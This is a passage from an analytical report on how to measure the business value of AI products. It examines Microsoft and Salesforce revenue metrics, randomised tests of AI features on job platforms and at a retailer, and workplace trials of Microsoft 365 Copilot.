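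Costs are even harder to determine. Microsoft reported a gross margin of 67 per cent for its whole cloud business in late 2025, but that business includes Azure and LinkedIn, and the margin on Copilot alone could be very different. Capital spending in the same quarter was $37.5 billion, about seven times the yearly list-price value of all Copilot seats at the time. That comparison overstates Copilot's costs, because most of the new data centres also serve Azure's customers.

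### Charging for use

Microsoft charges for long agent tasks by usage, in addition to charging per seat. The number of Copilot customers using paid credits grew by more than 75 per cent between July and September 2026, according to Millward's report of the October call. Credit use for agents on GitHub more than doubled. Hood expected other office workers to adopt metered pricing more slowly than programmers had.

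Metered revenue should be better evidence of usefulness than seat revenue, because customers who stop using an agent stop paying for it. Nadella went further, saying that spending is "tied directly to the value these agents deliver". But the meter measures how much work an agent does, not how useful that work is. An agent that needs three attempts at a briefing document can use more credits than one that gets it right the first time. Nadella seems aware of this, since he also said he doesn't want customers "token-maxxing", or running up use for its own sake.

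The number of customers using credits will also become harder to interpret. On 1 December 2026 Microsoft switched metering on by default for Copilot licences aimed at firms with up to 300 seats. Resellers can set the spending limit to zero, but some firms will start paying for credits because nobody changed the limit. The next growth figure will combine those firms with the ones that chose to pay.

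Metering also makes annual recurring revenue (ARR) harder to define, because the measure suits subscriptions much better than pay-as-you-go sales. If a customer buys $120,000 of credits that should last a year and uses them up in four months, the vendor could count $120,000, the size of the order, or $360,000, the yearly rate of use. Neither is obviously wrong, but the second assumes that the customer will keep buying.

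Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told investors in August 2026 that customers now buy AI per user, per agent, by consumption or by outcome. *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’* (Millward, 2026) reports that half of the bookings discussed on that call came from customers who wanted more credits.

### Agentforce

Salesforce sells customer relationship management software, which sales and service staff use to track their customers. Agentforce, launched in 2024, lets firms set up AI agents that work with the records in that software. Salesforce has usually reported Agentforce's annual recurring revenue (ARR) alongside a combined figure that includes Data 360, which brings a firm's customer data together.

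| End of quarter | Agentforce ARR | Agentforce and Data 360 ARR |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | no separate figure | over $1.2 billion |
| October 2025 | $540 million | nearly $1.4 billion |
| April 2026 | about $1.2 billion | nearly $3.4 billion |
| July 2026 | over $1.5 billion | nearly $3.9 billion |
| October 2026 | reportedly none | no new figure in press reports |

Babeș-Bolyai University's *Salesforce delivers record Q2 FY2026 results with $10.2bn revenue* contains the first combined figure. Salesforce (2025) put Agentforce at more than $500 million in its release for the quarter to October 2025, and Alpha Spread gives the figure as $540 million. The April figures come from Faisal's *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (2026), and the July 2026 figures come from Salesforce.

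Salesforce forecasts revenue of $46.25 billion to $46.4 billion for the year to January 2027, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Agentforce's $1.5 billion is 3.2 per cent of that, and the combined figure is 8.4 per cent. Both percentages are approximate because they compare a yearly rate on one date with a forecast for a whole year.

Which percentage to use depends on whether Data 360 counts as AI. Agents need well-organised data, but so do ordinary reports and marketing campaigns. Excluding Agentforce, the combined figure rose from about $0.9 billion in October 2025 to $2.2 billion in April 2026. Between those dates, Salesforce completed its purchase of Informatica, a data management company that now adds more than $400 million to revenue each quarter. Much of the increase probably came from Informatica's existing customers, so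 the combined figure is a poor guide to demand for AI.

Agentforce's own figure rose by about $300 million between April and July 2026, but Salesforce also began counting Slackbot and Headless 360 in it that quarter. Slackbot is an assistant in Salesforce's messaging program, Slack, and Headless 360 is a set of tools that lets outside agents, such as Anthropic's, reach a customer's data in Salesforce. Without a figure that excludes these products, readers can't tell how much of the increase came from higher Agentforce sales.

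The starting point is unclear too. Salesforce reported growth of 330 per cent in the year to October 2025, which implies ARR of about $126 million in October 2024, when Agentforce was new. It seems more likely that the earlier figure included older AI products than that Agentforce sold extremely well in its first weeks.

Counts of deals can also overstate sales. By December 2025, Salesforce had closed more than 18,500 Agentforce deals since launch, of which just over 9,500 were paid. In almost half of the deals, the customer had agreed to try or use the product without paying for it.

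### New names and new measures

Salesforce has also changed the labels on its products and accounts. Dina (2026) reports in *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* that the company added "Agentforce" to the names of about two dozen products in October 2025 and removed it from some of the biggest in September 2026. Its main sales product went from Sales Cloud to Agentforce Sales and back within a year.

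Between those two changes, in May 2026, Salesforce (2026) regrouped its revenue into two main categories, "Agentforce Apps" and "Data 360, Platform & Other", explaining that Agentforce was now "deeply embedded across every application". It also recalculated two earlier years on the same basis so that investors could compare them, which is good practice. But the first category evidently covers the company's long-established applications, with or without agents, so anyone who took it for sales of AI agents would overestimate those sales many times over.

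Faisal reports that the results Salesforce published on 2 December 2026 gave no separate revenue figure for Agentforce, and credits the news site Semafor with noticing this first. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026), written the same day, had to use earlier company figures for annual recurring revenue. Salesforce instead highlighted its count of Agentic Work Units, its term for tasks completed by its AI agents and features. The count reached 7.2 billion in the quarter, up from a restated 4 billion in the previous quarter.

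In August, Salesforce had put the count for that earlier quarter at 3.2 billion. The restatement raised that figure by 25 per cent, so growth came out at 80 per cent instead of 125 per cent. Salesforce therefore didn't restate the count to make its growth look better, but it did change the measure within about three months, just as that measure became its main one.

A count of tasks is also a weak substitute for revenue. On July's figures, each task corresponded to roughly 9 cents of annual recurring revenue (ARR). If that ratio had held in October, Agentforce ARR would have been about $2.7 billion, a figure Salesforce would presumably have published. More likely, tasks grew faster than revenue, perhaps because many came from features that customers get at no extra charge.

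Faisal suggests that Salesforce may have dropped the figure because of bundling, since a separate number means less once agents come with ordinary licences. Semafor noted that companies tend to stop publishing a metric when it no longer helps them. Both explanations may be true, but neither shows that Agentforce revenue fell. Other AI figures in the same results were strong, including a 180 per cent rise in AI bookings. Salesforce's shares fell by more than 10 per cent that evening, but Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, attributes the drop to a weak sales forecast for the next quarter.

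### How a price of $110 becomes AI revenue of $0, $10 or $110

A vendor has to decide what counts as AI revenue, even if it never changes its measures. Suppose each customer pays $100 a year for a product, and the vendor adds an AI assistant, raises the price to $110 and keeps every customer. Its yearly AI revenue per customer is zero if it counts only AI products with their own price, $10 if it counts the price rise, and $110 if it counts all sales of products that contain AI. Some vendors call the last kind "AI-influenced" revenue, a term with no standard meaning.

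The $10 figure is right only if the vendor would otherwise have kept the same customers at the old price. Suppose that without the assistant it would still have raised the price to $105, and would have lost ten customers to rivals that had one. It would then have earned 90 × $105, or $9,450. With the assistant it earns $11,000, so the assistant is worth $1,550, or $15.50 per customer.

Reported AI revenue can also overstate what an assistant adds to sales. Suppose nobody would have left for lack of an assistant, but eight customers leave because of the $110 price. The vendor now earns $10,120 (92 × $110) instead of the $10,500 it would have earned at $105. The assistant has reduced its sales by $380, before any computing costs, yet the vendor could report $920 of AI revenue by counting $10 per remaining customer.

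When Google bundled AI features into its standard plan, it gave up an add-on that sold for $20 per user per month and gained $2 per month from every user. If no customers left, Google earned more from the bundle as long as fewer than one user in ten had been buying the add-on. At Microsoft, one user in thirty was buying its add-on a year later, so the bundle may well have raised Google's revenue while making its AI revenue almost impossible to identify.

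AI sales can also replace other sales by the same vendor. Suppose a customer with 200 service staff pays $1,000 a year per seat. It spends $50,000 on agents that answer routine questions, and then needs 40 fewer seats. The vendor's AI revenue rises by $50,000, but its total revenue rises by only $10,000. Benioff said in December 2026 that seats were "durable". Total revenue would reflect any lost seat sales, but it also includes sales from acquisitions.

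Salesforce's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $11.3 billion, up 11 per cent on the year. Salesforce (2026) attributes $456 million of that to Informatica. Without Informatica, revenue grew by about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in the quarter to October 2025, before the purchase. In the quarter to October 2026, growth without Informatica recovered to between 8 and 9 per cent, though this includes any revenue from Fin, a customer service company Salesforce bought that autumn. Agentforce's annual recurring revenue roughly tripled over the year, but the company did not clearly grow faster. AI sales may have replaced other sales, or Agentforce may have offset a slowdown in the rest of the business that would have happened anyway.

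Profit can also be a misleading measure of AI feature sales, because it includes gains on vendors' shares in AI companies. In the quarter to July 2026, Salesforce had net income of $3.53 billion and a gain on investments of $2.61 billion, largely from its stake in Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q2 shines amid AI demand* (2026). That gain was larger than a year of Agentforce revenue at the July rate. Microsoft booked a $3.2 billion gain on its own Anthropic stake between April and June.

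### The case for a larger effect

The percentages are low partly because Salesforce and Microsoft have had decades to build up sales of their other products, so even a very successful new one would start as a small share. Agentforce makes up 3 per cent of Salesforce's sales but a much larger share of its growth. In the year to July 2026, Salesforce's quarterly revenue rose by $1.1 billion, or $4.4 billion at a yearly rate. Without the acquisition of Informatica, the yearly figure would be about $2.6 billion. Agentforce's ARR rose by about $1.1 billion over the same period, which is about two-fifths of the growth excluding Informatica.

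The estimate assumes that every Agentforce sale was an additional one and that the wider definition added little, so it is probably too high. Still, a product can contribute a great deal to a vendor's growth while making up very little of its total sales. Agentforce's future share of revenue is also hard to predict from 3 per cent in the third year. If the rest of Salesforce's revenue stayed flat, Agentforce would reach about 20 per cent of the total in three years by doubling annually, but only about 4 per cent by growing 10 per cent a year.

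Vendors may gain most from customers who don't leave. Investors had feared that AI would lead firms to drop packaged software, in some cases by building their own. Salesforce's Marc Benioff mocked this idea as the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", and pointed to near-record-low attrition in the quarter to July 2026 and the strongest growth in net new orders for four years. On yearly revenue of about $46 billion, cutting attrition by one percentage point would be worth about $460 million a year, almost a third of Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, but none of it would appear as AI revenue.

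It is difficult to show that AI kept Salesforce's customers. Moving a company's customer records to another system is slow and expensive, and Salesforce's attrition was lower or nearly as low in years before it sold AI agents. Benioff said in December that the company had lengthened its contracts "across all segments", and a customer with two years left on its contract can't show its dissatisfaction by leaving. Comparing the renewal rates of customers with and without Agentforce wouldn't help much, because the firms that buy more from a vendor are usually the ones that already like it. A fair comparison would require Salesforce to choose at random which customers get the feature, then wait for their contracts to come up for renewal.

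## Product experiments: what happens when a feature is switched on for some customers

Online shops and marketplaces can run A/B tests, in which they switch a feature on for a random half of their customers and compare them with the rest. The best-documented tests give mixed results. AI drafts of job posts led to more posts but no more hires, while writing help on résumés got more jobseekers hired. At one large retailer, the effects of new AI features ranged from a 16 per cent rise in sales to no detectable change.

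### How a company runs a test

The customers who get the feature form the treatment group, and the rest form the control group. After some days or weeks, the company compares the two groups' averages.

The comparison has to cover everyone who was offered the feature, including those who ignored it. People who open a shopping assistant may already be about to buy something, so comparing them with people who never opened it would count purchases they had already planned as an effect of the assistant. Including the people who ignored the feature, however, dilutes the measured effect. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) reports that by July 2025 about 6 per cent of users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, had ever started a chat with its built-in assistant. If such an assistant raised spending by 10 per cent among those users, and they had previously spent as much as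 everyone else, average spending across all users would rise by only 0.6 per cent.

The company also has to choose which outcome to measure. Clicks are plentiful and arrive within seconds, purchases are rarer, and renewals can take a year. But clicks are a poor measure of how well some AI features work. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) that someone who reads an AI answer on Microsoft's search page and leaves without clicking may have found what they needed.

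Averages that leave out inactive people can also mislead. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on Meta's chatbots, measures "engagement depth" as the average activity of people who were active at all. If a new feature attracts many occasional users, that average can fall even if nobody does less than before. Meta also tracks how many people are active, which helps prevent this misreading. The same problem comes up when a tool changes who posts a job.

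### AI drafts of job posts

In *More, but Worse*, Wiles and Horton (2024) studied 181,962 employers who had just joined an online market for remote work, such as programming and design. Between 7 June and 20 July 2023, the platform randomly offered some employers an AI first draft of their job post. Those who accepted described the job in a sentence or two, received a full draft and could edit it before publishing. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, and most employers who used it published the draft unedited.

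| Outcome | Not offered AI | Offered AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who published a post | 24.8% | 30.4% |
| Average time spent writing | 8.1 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Median length of post | 56 words | 88 words |
| Applications per post | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Posts that led to a hire within 14 days | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| Employers who hired anyone within 14 days | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The feature made no measurable difference to the number of employers who hired someone, which is what the market exists for, although a product manager who tracked posts, writing time or applications would have called it a success. The margin of error on the hiring result is about 0.2 percentage points either way, so the experiment rules out a rise in hiring of more than about 4 per cent.

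More posts and more applications led to no more hires for two reasons. First, the tool attracted employers who were less serious about hiring. They messaged fewer of their applicants, and Emma Wiles told MIT Sloan that some only wanted to see who was out there. Second, the posts became vaguer. An employer who might have asked for four years of experience with a particular programming language instead asked for an experienced go-getter. On a measure of how much each post resembled all the others, the average rose by about a tenth of the range between the most distinctive post and the most generic.

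It is hard to tell how much each reason contributed. If the additional posts had led to no hires and the rest had done as well as before, the share of posts leading to a hire would have fallen to 15.7 per cent, as it did. So the fall doesn't prove that the AI made serious employers' posts less likely to lead to a hire, although it must have done so if any of the additional posts led to one. A better model could write more specific posts, perhaps by asking the employer a few questions first, but it would make posting just as easy for people who don't intend to hire.

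The tool saved time for the employers who used it but left jobseekers worse off. Posts in the treatment group drew 106,565 more applications than those in the control group but led to no additional hires. In the latest version of the study, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) estimate that jobseekers' losses per post were six times the value of the employers' time savings. Before the tool arrived, a long, detailed post was a sign that the employer had made an effort. Wiles suggests charging employers ten cents or a dollar for a draft to deter those who aren't serious.

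### Writing help for jobseekers

An experiment on the jobseekers' side of an online labour market had a better result. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, studied nearly half a million new jobseekers, some of whom got software help writing their résumés. Employers hired those who got help 8 per cent more often in their first month than those who didn't, and at 10 per cent higher wages according to the journal version. Their résumés had fewer errors and were easier to read, and employers were no less satisfied with them once hired.

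The résumé software was not generative AI. It improved text the jobseekers had already written, so the facts about their skills still came from them. The job-post tool expanded two sentences into a page, so it had to add details of its own. The résumé help also didn't lead people to send more applications, so employers did not get a surge of candidates with little interest in the job. These differences could explain the better result, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

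The 8 per cent difference may also overstate the increase in total hiring. Suppose two equal groups of jobseekers compete for 200 jobs and would normally get 100 each. If better résumés shift four jobs from one group to the other, the groups get 104 and 96, a gap of about 8 per cent with no increase in total hiring. The jobseekers who get help benefit either way, but the platform, which needs more matches overall, might gain nothing.

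### Seven features at one retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison. It analyses tests of seven generative AI features that a large cross-border shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024, with detailed sales data for five of the features. The table shows 95 per cent margins of error, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

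| AI feature | Control group | Sample and duration | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | Notice that no service was available | 44,614 consumers, two months | +16.3% (± 11.3) |
| Search queries translated by meaning | Basic translation | 1.85 million consumers, nine days per language | +2.9% (± 2.8) |
| Product descriptions | Existing text, if any | 4.77 million consumers, one week per language | +2.1% (± 1.7) |
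| Personalised push messages | Staff-written messages | 13.7 million consumers, first day of a month-long test | +1.6% (± 6.4) |
| Titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | 1.24 million products, 12 days | −4.5% (± 7.8) |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the gain for search is barely so. They came from more people buying something rather than from bigger purchases. Customers did not return more products or give worse ratings afterwards, which is some evidence that the AI hadn't led them to buy things they didn't want. Gains were larger among people who had bought little on the platform before.

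The platform's own analysts supplied the results for the other two features, without margins of error. An agent that helped sellers contest chargebacks, where a buyer disputes a payment, raised their success rate by 15 per cent. Live translation for customer service staff in the Philippines raised customer satisfaction by 5.2 per cent.

Fang and colleagues estimate, under generous assumptions, that the AI features were worth about $5 a year in additional sales per consumer. They scale each result up to a full year as if the effect would not fade, assume that a typical consumer uses the chatbot every two months, and add up the features' effects as if no feature took sales from another. They also include the push messages, whose effect on sales could be zero. The $5 is revenue, and they had no data on what the features cost to build and run.

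### Where the features helped

Fang and colleagues think the results depend mostly on what the AI replaced, and two of their comparisons support this. The chatbot's 16.3 per cent gain was over no service at all. Its gain over human staff was 3.7 per cent, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could have been somewhat better or worse than people. In the English-language test of product descriptions, sales rose by 6.5 per cent for products with fewer than 50 words of text and did not rise significantly for the others.

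That is fairly good evidence, because both comparisons use the same feature and change only what it is compared with. It also suggests that a chatbot may have little effect at a shop that already answers its customers' questions. Combining a chatbot with human staff may still help. Customers served by the chatbot, with staff handling the questions it couldn't resolve, spent 11.5 per cent more than those served only by people, but that result is close enough to the margin of error to need repeating.

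Training the model for the particular job also seems to matter. The retailer had not adapted its model to advertising, and the rewritten titles dropped phrases such as "New Arrival" that sellers use to attract attention. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) note that AI-written ads do not reliably get more clicks than human-written ones, and propose training the model on click data.

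Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a Meta feature that suggests variations of an advertiser's text. The test covered 34,849 American advertisers on Facebook over ten weeks in early 2024. Some had a model trained on past clicks, and the rest had an older AI model. The first group's ads got a 6.7 per cent higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. Because both groups had AI, the test measures the value of better training and doesn't show whether using AI text is better than not using it.

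Newer product tests have also had mixed results. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) describes a test in April and May 2026 in which a language model reordered the properties that a search system had found. Clicks rose by 5.3 per cent and scheduled visits by 4.8 per cent. The rise in visits is the more convincing result, because arranging a visit takes effort. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports no consistent benefit from language-model functions in a nutrition chatbot. Users who could ask for advice opened the chatbot on more days, but they also got a weekly message encouraging them to do so.

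Even a clearly better model may not change what customers do. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) calls it a common problem that an updated model passes a company's internal benchmarks and then shows no gain in a live test. More text doesn't always help readers, either. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), people with AI assistance produced more content, but readers didn't find the platform better with any of the AI tools.

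### The effect of the word "AI"

A feature's name can also affect sales. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* describes one experiment in which people saw descriptions of a smart television that differed only in whether they included the words "artificial intelligence". Across several products and services, the term made people less willing to buy, apparently because it lowered their emotional trust. The effect was stronger for riskier products. One of the researchers told Fortune (2024) that they had compared "AI" with "high tech", so the result concerns the choice between two labels for advanced technology. It is also based on what people said they would buy rather than on actual sales.

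*AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, whose participation was about a quarter lower when they were told that AI would match them with employers. Telling them that humans would do the matching had no such effect. That is a large effect for a short message, but jobseekers may have been put off by expecting more competition under an AI system, a concern that someone buying a television would not have.

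The AI label doesn't always put people off. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 396 participants were more willing to buy from a company when AI, rather than a person, checked that the company followed moral rules. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that people expected more of a system described as "AI-assisted", though the description did not improve their performance or make the system seem easier to use.

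If sales fall after a vendor adds an AI button, the feature may be useful but have an off-putting name, or it may be unhelpful but have an appealing one. A test with three groups of customers would separate the effect of the feature from the effect of its name: one group without the feature, one with it under a neutral name, and one with it labelled "AI".

### Why small effects go unseen

The earlier rule of thumb for sample sizes has a simpler form when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a customer buys:

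n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of visitors who buy without the feature, and d is the change in that share. Suppose 5 per cent of visitors buy something and a feature raises that share to 5.05 per cent, a relative increase of 1 per cent. Then d is 0.0005, and n, the number of people needed in each group, is 16 × 0.0475 / 0.00000025, or about 3 million.

For a shop with $1 billion in yearly sales, a 1 per cent rise is worth $10 million, but most companies could never detect it. With 100,000 customers per group, a shop could reliably detect only a rise of about 5.5 per cent or more. Low take-up makes detection much harder because it shrinks the average effect, and halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. A test of the travel assistant, with its diluted effect of 0.6 per cent, would need over 8 million people per group.

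Spending is even harder to measure than purchases, because a few large orders can distort the average. In the test of the retailer's push messages, Fang and colleagues analysed only the first day, when 0.16 per cent of recipients bought anything, and spending varied enormously among those who did. To detect a 1.6 per cent rise in sales reliably, they would have needed about 226 million people in each group, but they had fewer than 7 million. Only about 40 per cent of the treatment group got AI-written messages, which diluted the effect. The test did find a 3 per cent rise in the number of buyers, but even for that it was smaller than the sample-size formula recommends, and small tests tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

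*Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) reports a test of a travel chatbot's tone with 282 users split into three groups. If 5 per cent of users normally made a purchase, groups of that size could reliably detect an increase only if the rate rose to about 14 per cent or more.

The problem is worse for vendors of business software, because they often have to assign whole firms rather than individual people to each group. Suppose 90 per cent of customer firms renew each year and an AI assistant raises that to 91 per cent. To detect that increase, a vendor would need 14,400 firms in each group and would have to withhold the assistant from one group until those firms' contracts ended.

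A more sensitive outcome measure can help. Hwang and colleagues built a measure of whether a search session succeeded, and across about 4,000 of Microsoft's experiments it was roughly 2.5 times as sensitive as counting how often people came back. When they compared the two measures in 12 experiments, the two agreed in seven and disagreed in one, and the new measure was inconclusive in the other four. Meta chose clicks over purchases for similar reasons. Such substitutes can be misleading, though. In the job-post experiment, every early measure improved but hiring did not.

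### What published tests leave out

Companies decide which tests the public sees. If a company tests 40 useless features, on average one will show a statistically significant gain by luck, and that result will be the most appealing one to present at a conference. The retailer used AI in more than 40 applications by 2024 and more than 60 by 2025, but Fang and colleagues report on only seven, which managers had picked because they looked promising. One of the researchers worked for the company and two others were consultants to it. The researchers did publish the failures along with the successes, and the job-post result was unflattering to the platform that allowed it, but the published average is probably still better than the true one.

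Some company figures come without a test. Amazon credited its shopping assistant, Rufus, with $12 billion in incremental sales in its 2025 results, according to Marketplace Pulse's *How Marketplace Sellers Are Using AI*. That figure depends on an estimate of what the same shoppers would have bought without Rufus, which nobody outside Amazon can check without a published comparison. Even an experiment may not test the feature a reader expects. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) describes adding language-model features to the recommendations on Autodesk's website and reports significant gains from a live test, but those features were switched off during the test. The gains came from replacing an old rule-based system with a different kind of machine learning.

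Most tests are also too short to show whether customers stay. The retailer's tests ran between one week and two months. Customers can try a new feature out of curiosity and soon stop using it, or they can take months to learn to use it well, and a nine-day test would miss both. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* notes that companies can rarely withhold a feature from a control group long enough to observe the business results they care about.

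Finally, a feature may help people in a test partly because their rivals don't have it. Competing retailers did not have time to respond to the chatbot, and some of its gain in sales may disappear once they all have one. Such an advantage can fade quickly, as it did with tailored cover letters, which had been valuable largely because most applicants didn't bother to write them. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that access to an AI cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com got applicants more replies from employers. After the tool's launch, however, the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply weakened by 51 per cent, and employers gave more weight to an applicant's past work on the platform. That comparison over time was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed. But Galdin and Silbert (2025) also found that employers on the site stopped paying more for tailored applications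 once AI writing had spread.

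## Workplace trials: what AI assistants do to time and output

When employees get an AI feature, researchers can time their work and sometimes count what they produce. Most trials since 2023 have found that assistants save time on some tasks. The evidence of higher output is strong in customer support and mixed in programming. There is hardly any in office work, partly because few trials there have measured output.

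### Email, documents and meetings

The best evidence on office assistants comes from a randomised experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers, chosen at random, got a licence, and the firms agreed to keep the groups unchanged for six months. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent in each program, so the results don't depend on workers' memories.

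| Weekly measure | Average before | Change for everyone given a licence | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.7 | −1.3* | −3.6* |
| Hours in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | +1.4* | +4.0* |
| Hours in Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Email threads answered | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

*Statistically significant. The figures for documents cover only workers who regularly used Word.

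Regular users are those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Dillon and colleagues estimated the change for them by attributing the whole gap between the two randomly chosen groups to these users. If occasional users also saved some time, the 3.6-hour estimate is too high. The 1.3-hour estimate does not depend on that assumption and is the better guide for a firm that buys a seat for everyone. It is about 3 per cent of a 40-hour week.

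Workers with Copilot answered about as many email threads as before, and no more slowly. However, part of the saving in email time may come from how the software counts it. The software ends an email session only after 15 minutes pass without the user opening another message, so someone who handles email in fewer, longer batches will record less email time even if each message takes as long as before. Copilot users started to batch their email more. The logs also do not record the quality of the replies.

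People used Copilot most in Teams, yet their time in meetings did not fall. Dillon and colleagues think this is because people can change how they handle their own inbox, but a shorter meeting requires everyone to agree. The typical participant had only one close colleague with a licence. Having more made no clear difference, but even in the better-equipped half of the sample only 37 per cent of close colleagues had Copilot, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when a whole team has it. Opposite changes at different firms may also have cancelled out in the average. The companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found as many firms where meeting time fell significantly as firms where it rose.

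Documents written with colleagues took an average of twelve days to finish, and regular Copilot users finished them about three days sooner. But workers with Copilot did not complete significantly more documents overall. The experiment did not measure productivity directly, so nobody knows what people did with the time they saved on email. Dillon and colleagues consider their results consistent with Danish evidence that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or working hours.

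Use was also uneven. The average participant with a licence used Copilot in 41 per cent of weeks, and firm averages ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. The data come from the first months of a new product, which ran on models that are now far out of date. A firm that gave everyone the 2026 version could get a very different result.

### The British government's 26 minutes a day

A more widely quoted estimate is that the same product saves users 26 minutes a day, which adds up to 13 days over a working year. It comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a trial with 20,000 licences at 12 British government organisations in the last three months of 2024. In a survey towards the end of the trial, users estimated how much time they saved each day by choosing from ranges that ran from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts took the middle of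 each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results.

ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented the result as a significant boost to productivity. But the trial did not measure how much work anyone produced, and it had no comparison group without Copilot. Microsoft more cautiously calls it a "user perception study".

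Only 7,115 people answered the survey, and they seem to have been keener on Copilot than the other licence holders. Two per cent said they had never used it, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those who didn't answer saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 licences would be about 9 minutes. So even if every estimate was accurate, the true average could be between 9 and 26 minutes, or a little more if the busiest users didn't have time to reply.

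One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, ran a more detailed study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70 per cent to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. For one week, 300 of these users kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators then corrected the estimates by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the person had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

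| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | Hours saved after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying the average time saved on each kind of task by the number of such tasks in the diaries gives a saving of roughly 4.6 hours per person per week before the correction and 2 hours after it. The correction is a little harsh, because an analysis that nobody would otherwise have done may still be worth having. Still, more than half of the reported saving depended on drafts that people threw away or work they would not otherwise have done.

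The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised two reports in 13 minutes, compared with 42 for those without, and did so more accurately. They wrote emails no faster, but the emails were better. They made slides in 11 minutes rather than 18.5, but the slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those made without Copilot. They took longer to analyse a spreadsheet and made more mistakes, although the diaries had shown a clear time saving on data analysis. With two or three people in each group, differences in skill could easily explain these results.

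The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without Copilot licences had noticed no improvement in those who had them. Some users spent the saved time on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. The department says productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it collected little data on it, so the finding is only weak evidence that Copilot had no effect. Licence holders also averaged just 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so a visible change in the department's output would have been surprising.

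A third evaluation, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), added a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users between February and March 2025. After adjusting for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day "across 8 routine tasks". Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, so they were not randomly assigned, and both groups estimated their own times.

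It is also unclear what the 19 minutes refers to. The same evaluation reports daily savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails, so 19 looks like an average per task rather than a total. That average is hard to believe unless most people did only a few of the eight tasks, because saving 19 minutes on each would add up to more than two and a half hours a day.

The Australian government's trial of Microsoft Copilot covered nearly 6,000 licences at 56 agencies and reported time savings of up to an hour a day, but some questions drew only a few hundred answers, according to The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results*.

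Still, the civil servants' estimates are not very far from measured times. In the randomised experiment, time spent on email alone fell by 1.3 hours a week, or about 15 minutes a day. Copilot seems fairly likely to have saved office workers some time even in 2024, but none of these trials can show whether their employers got more work done.

### Why customer support shows clearer gains

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a tool that suggested replies to customer support agents during chats. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the tool resolved about 14 per cent more issues per hour, according to the summary in *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A staggered rollout is weaker evidence than random assignment, because managers may have had reasons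 for choosing who went first. But unlike the office trials, this study found a gain in finished work, and the tool was older than ChatGPT.

New and less skilled agents gained the most. The researchers think this is because the model had learned from past conversations what the best agents do, and its suggestions helped agents who had not yet worked this out. Experienced agents already knew most of what it suggested.

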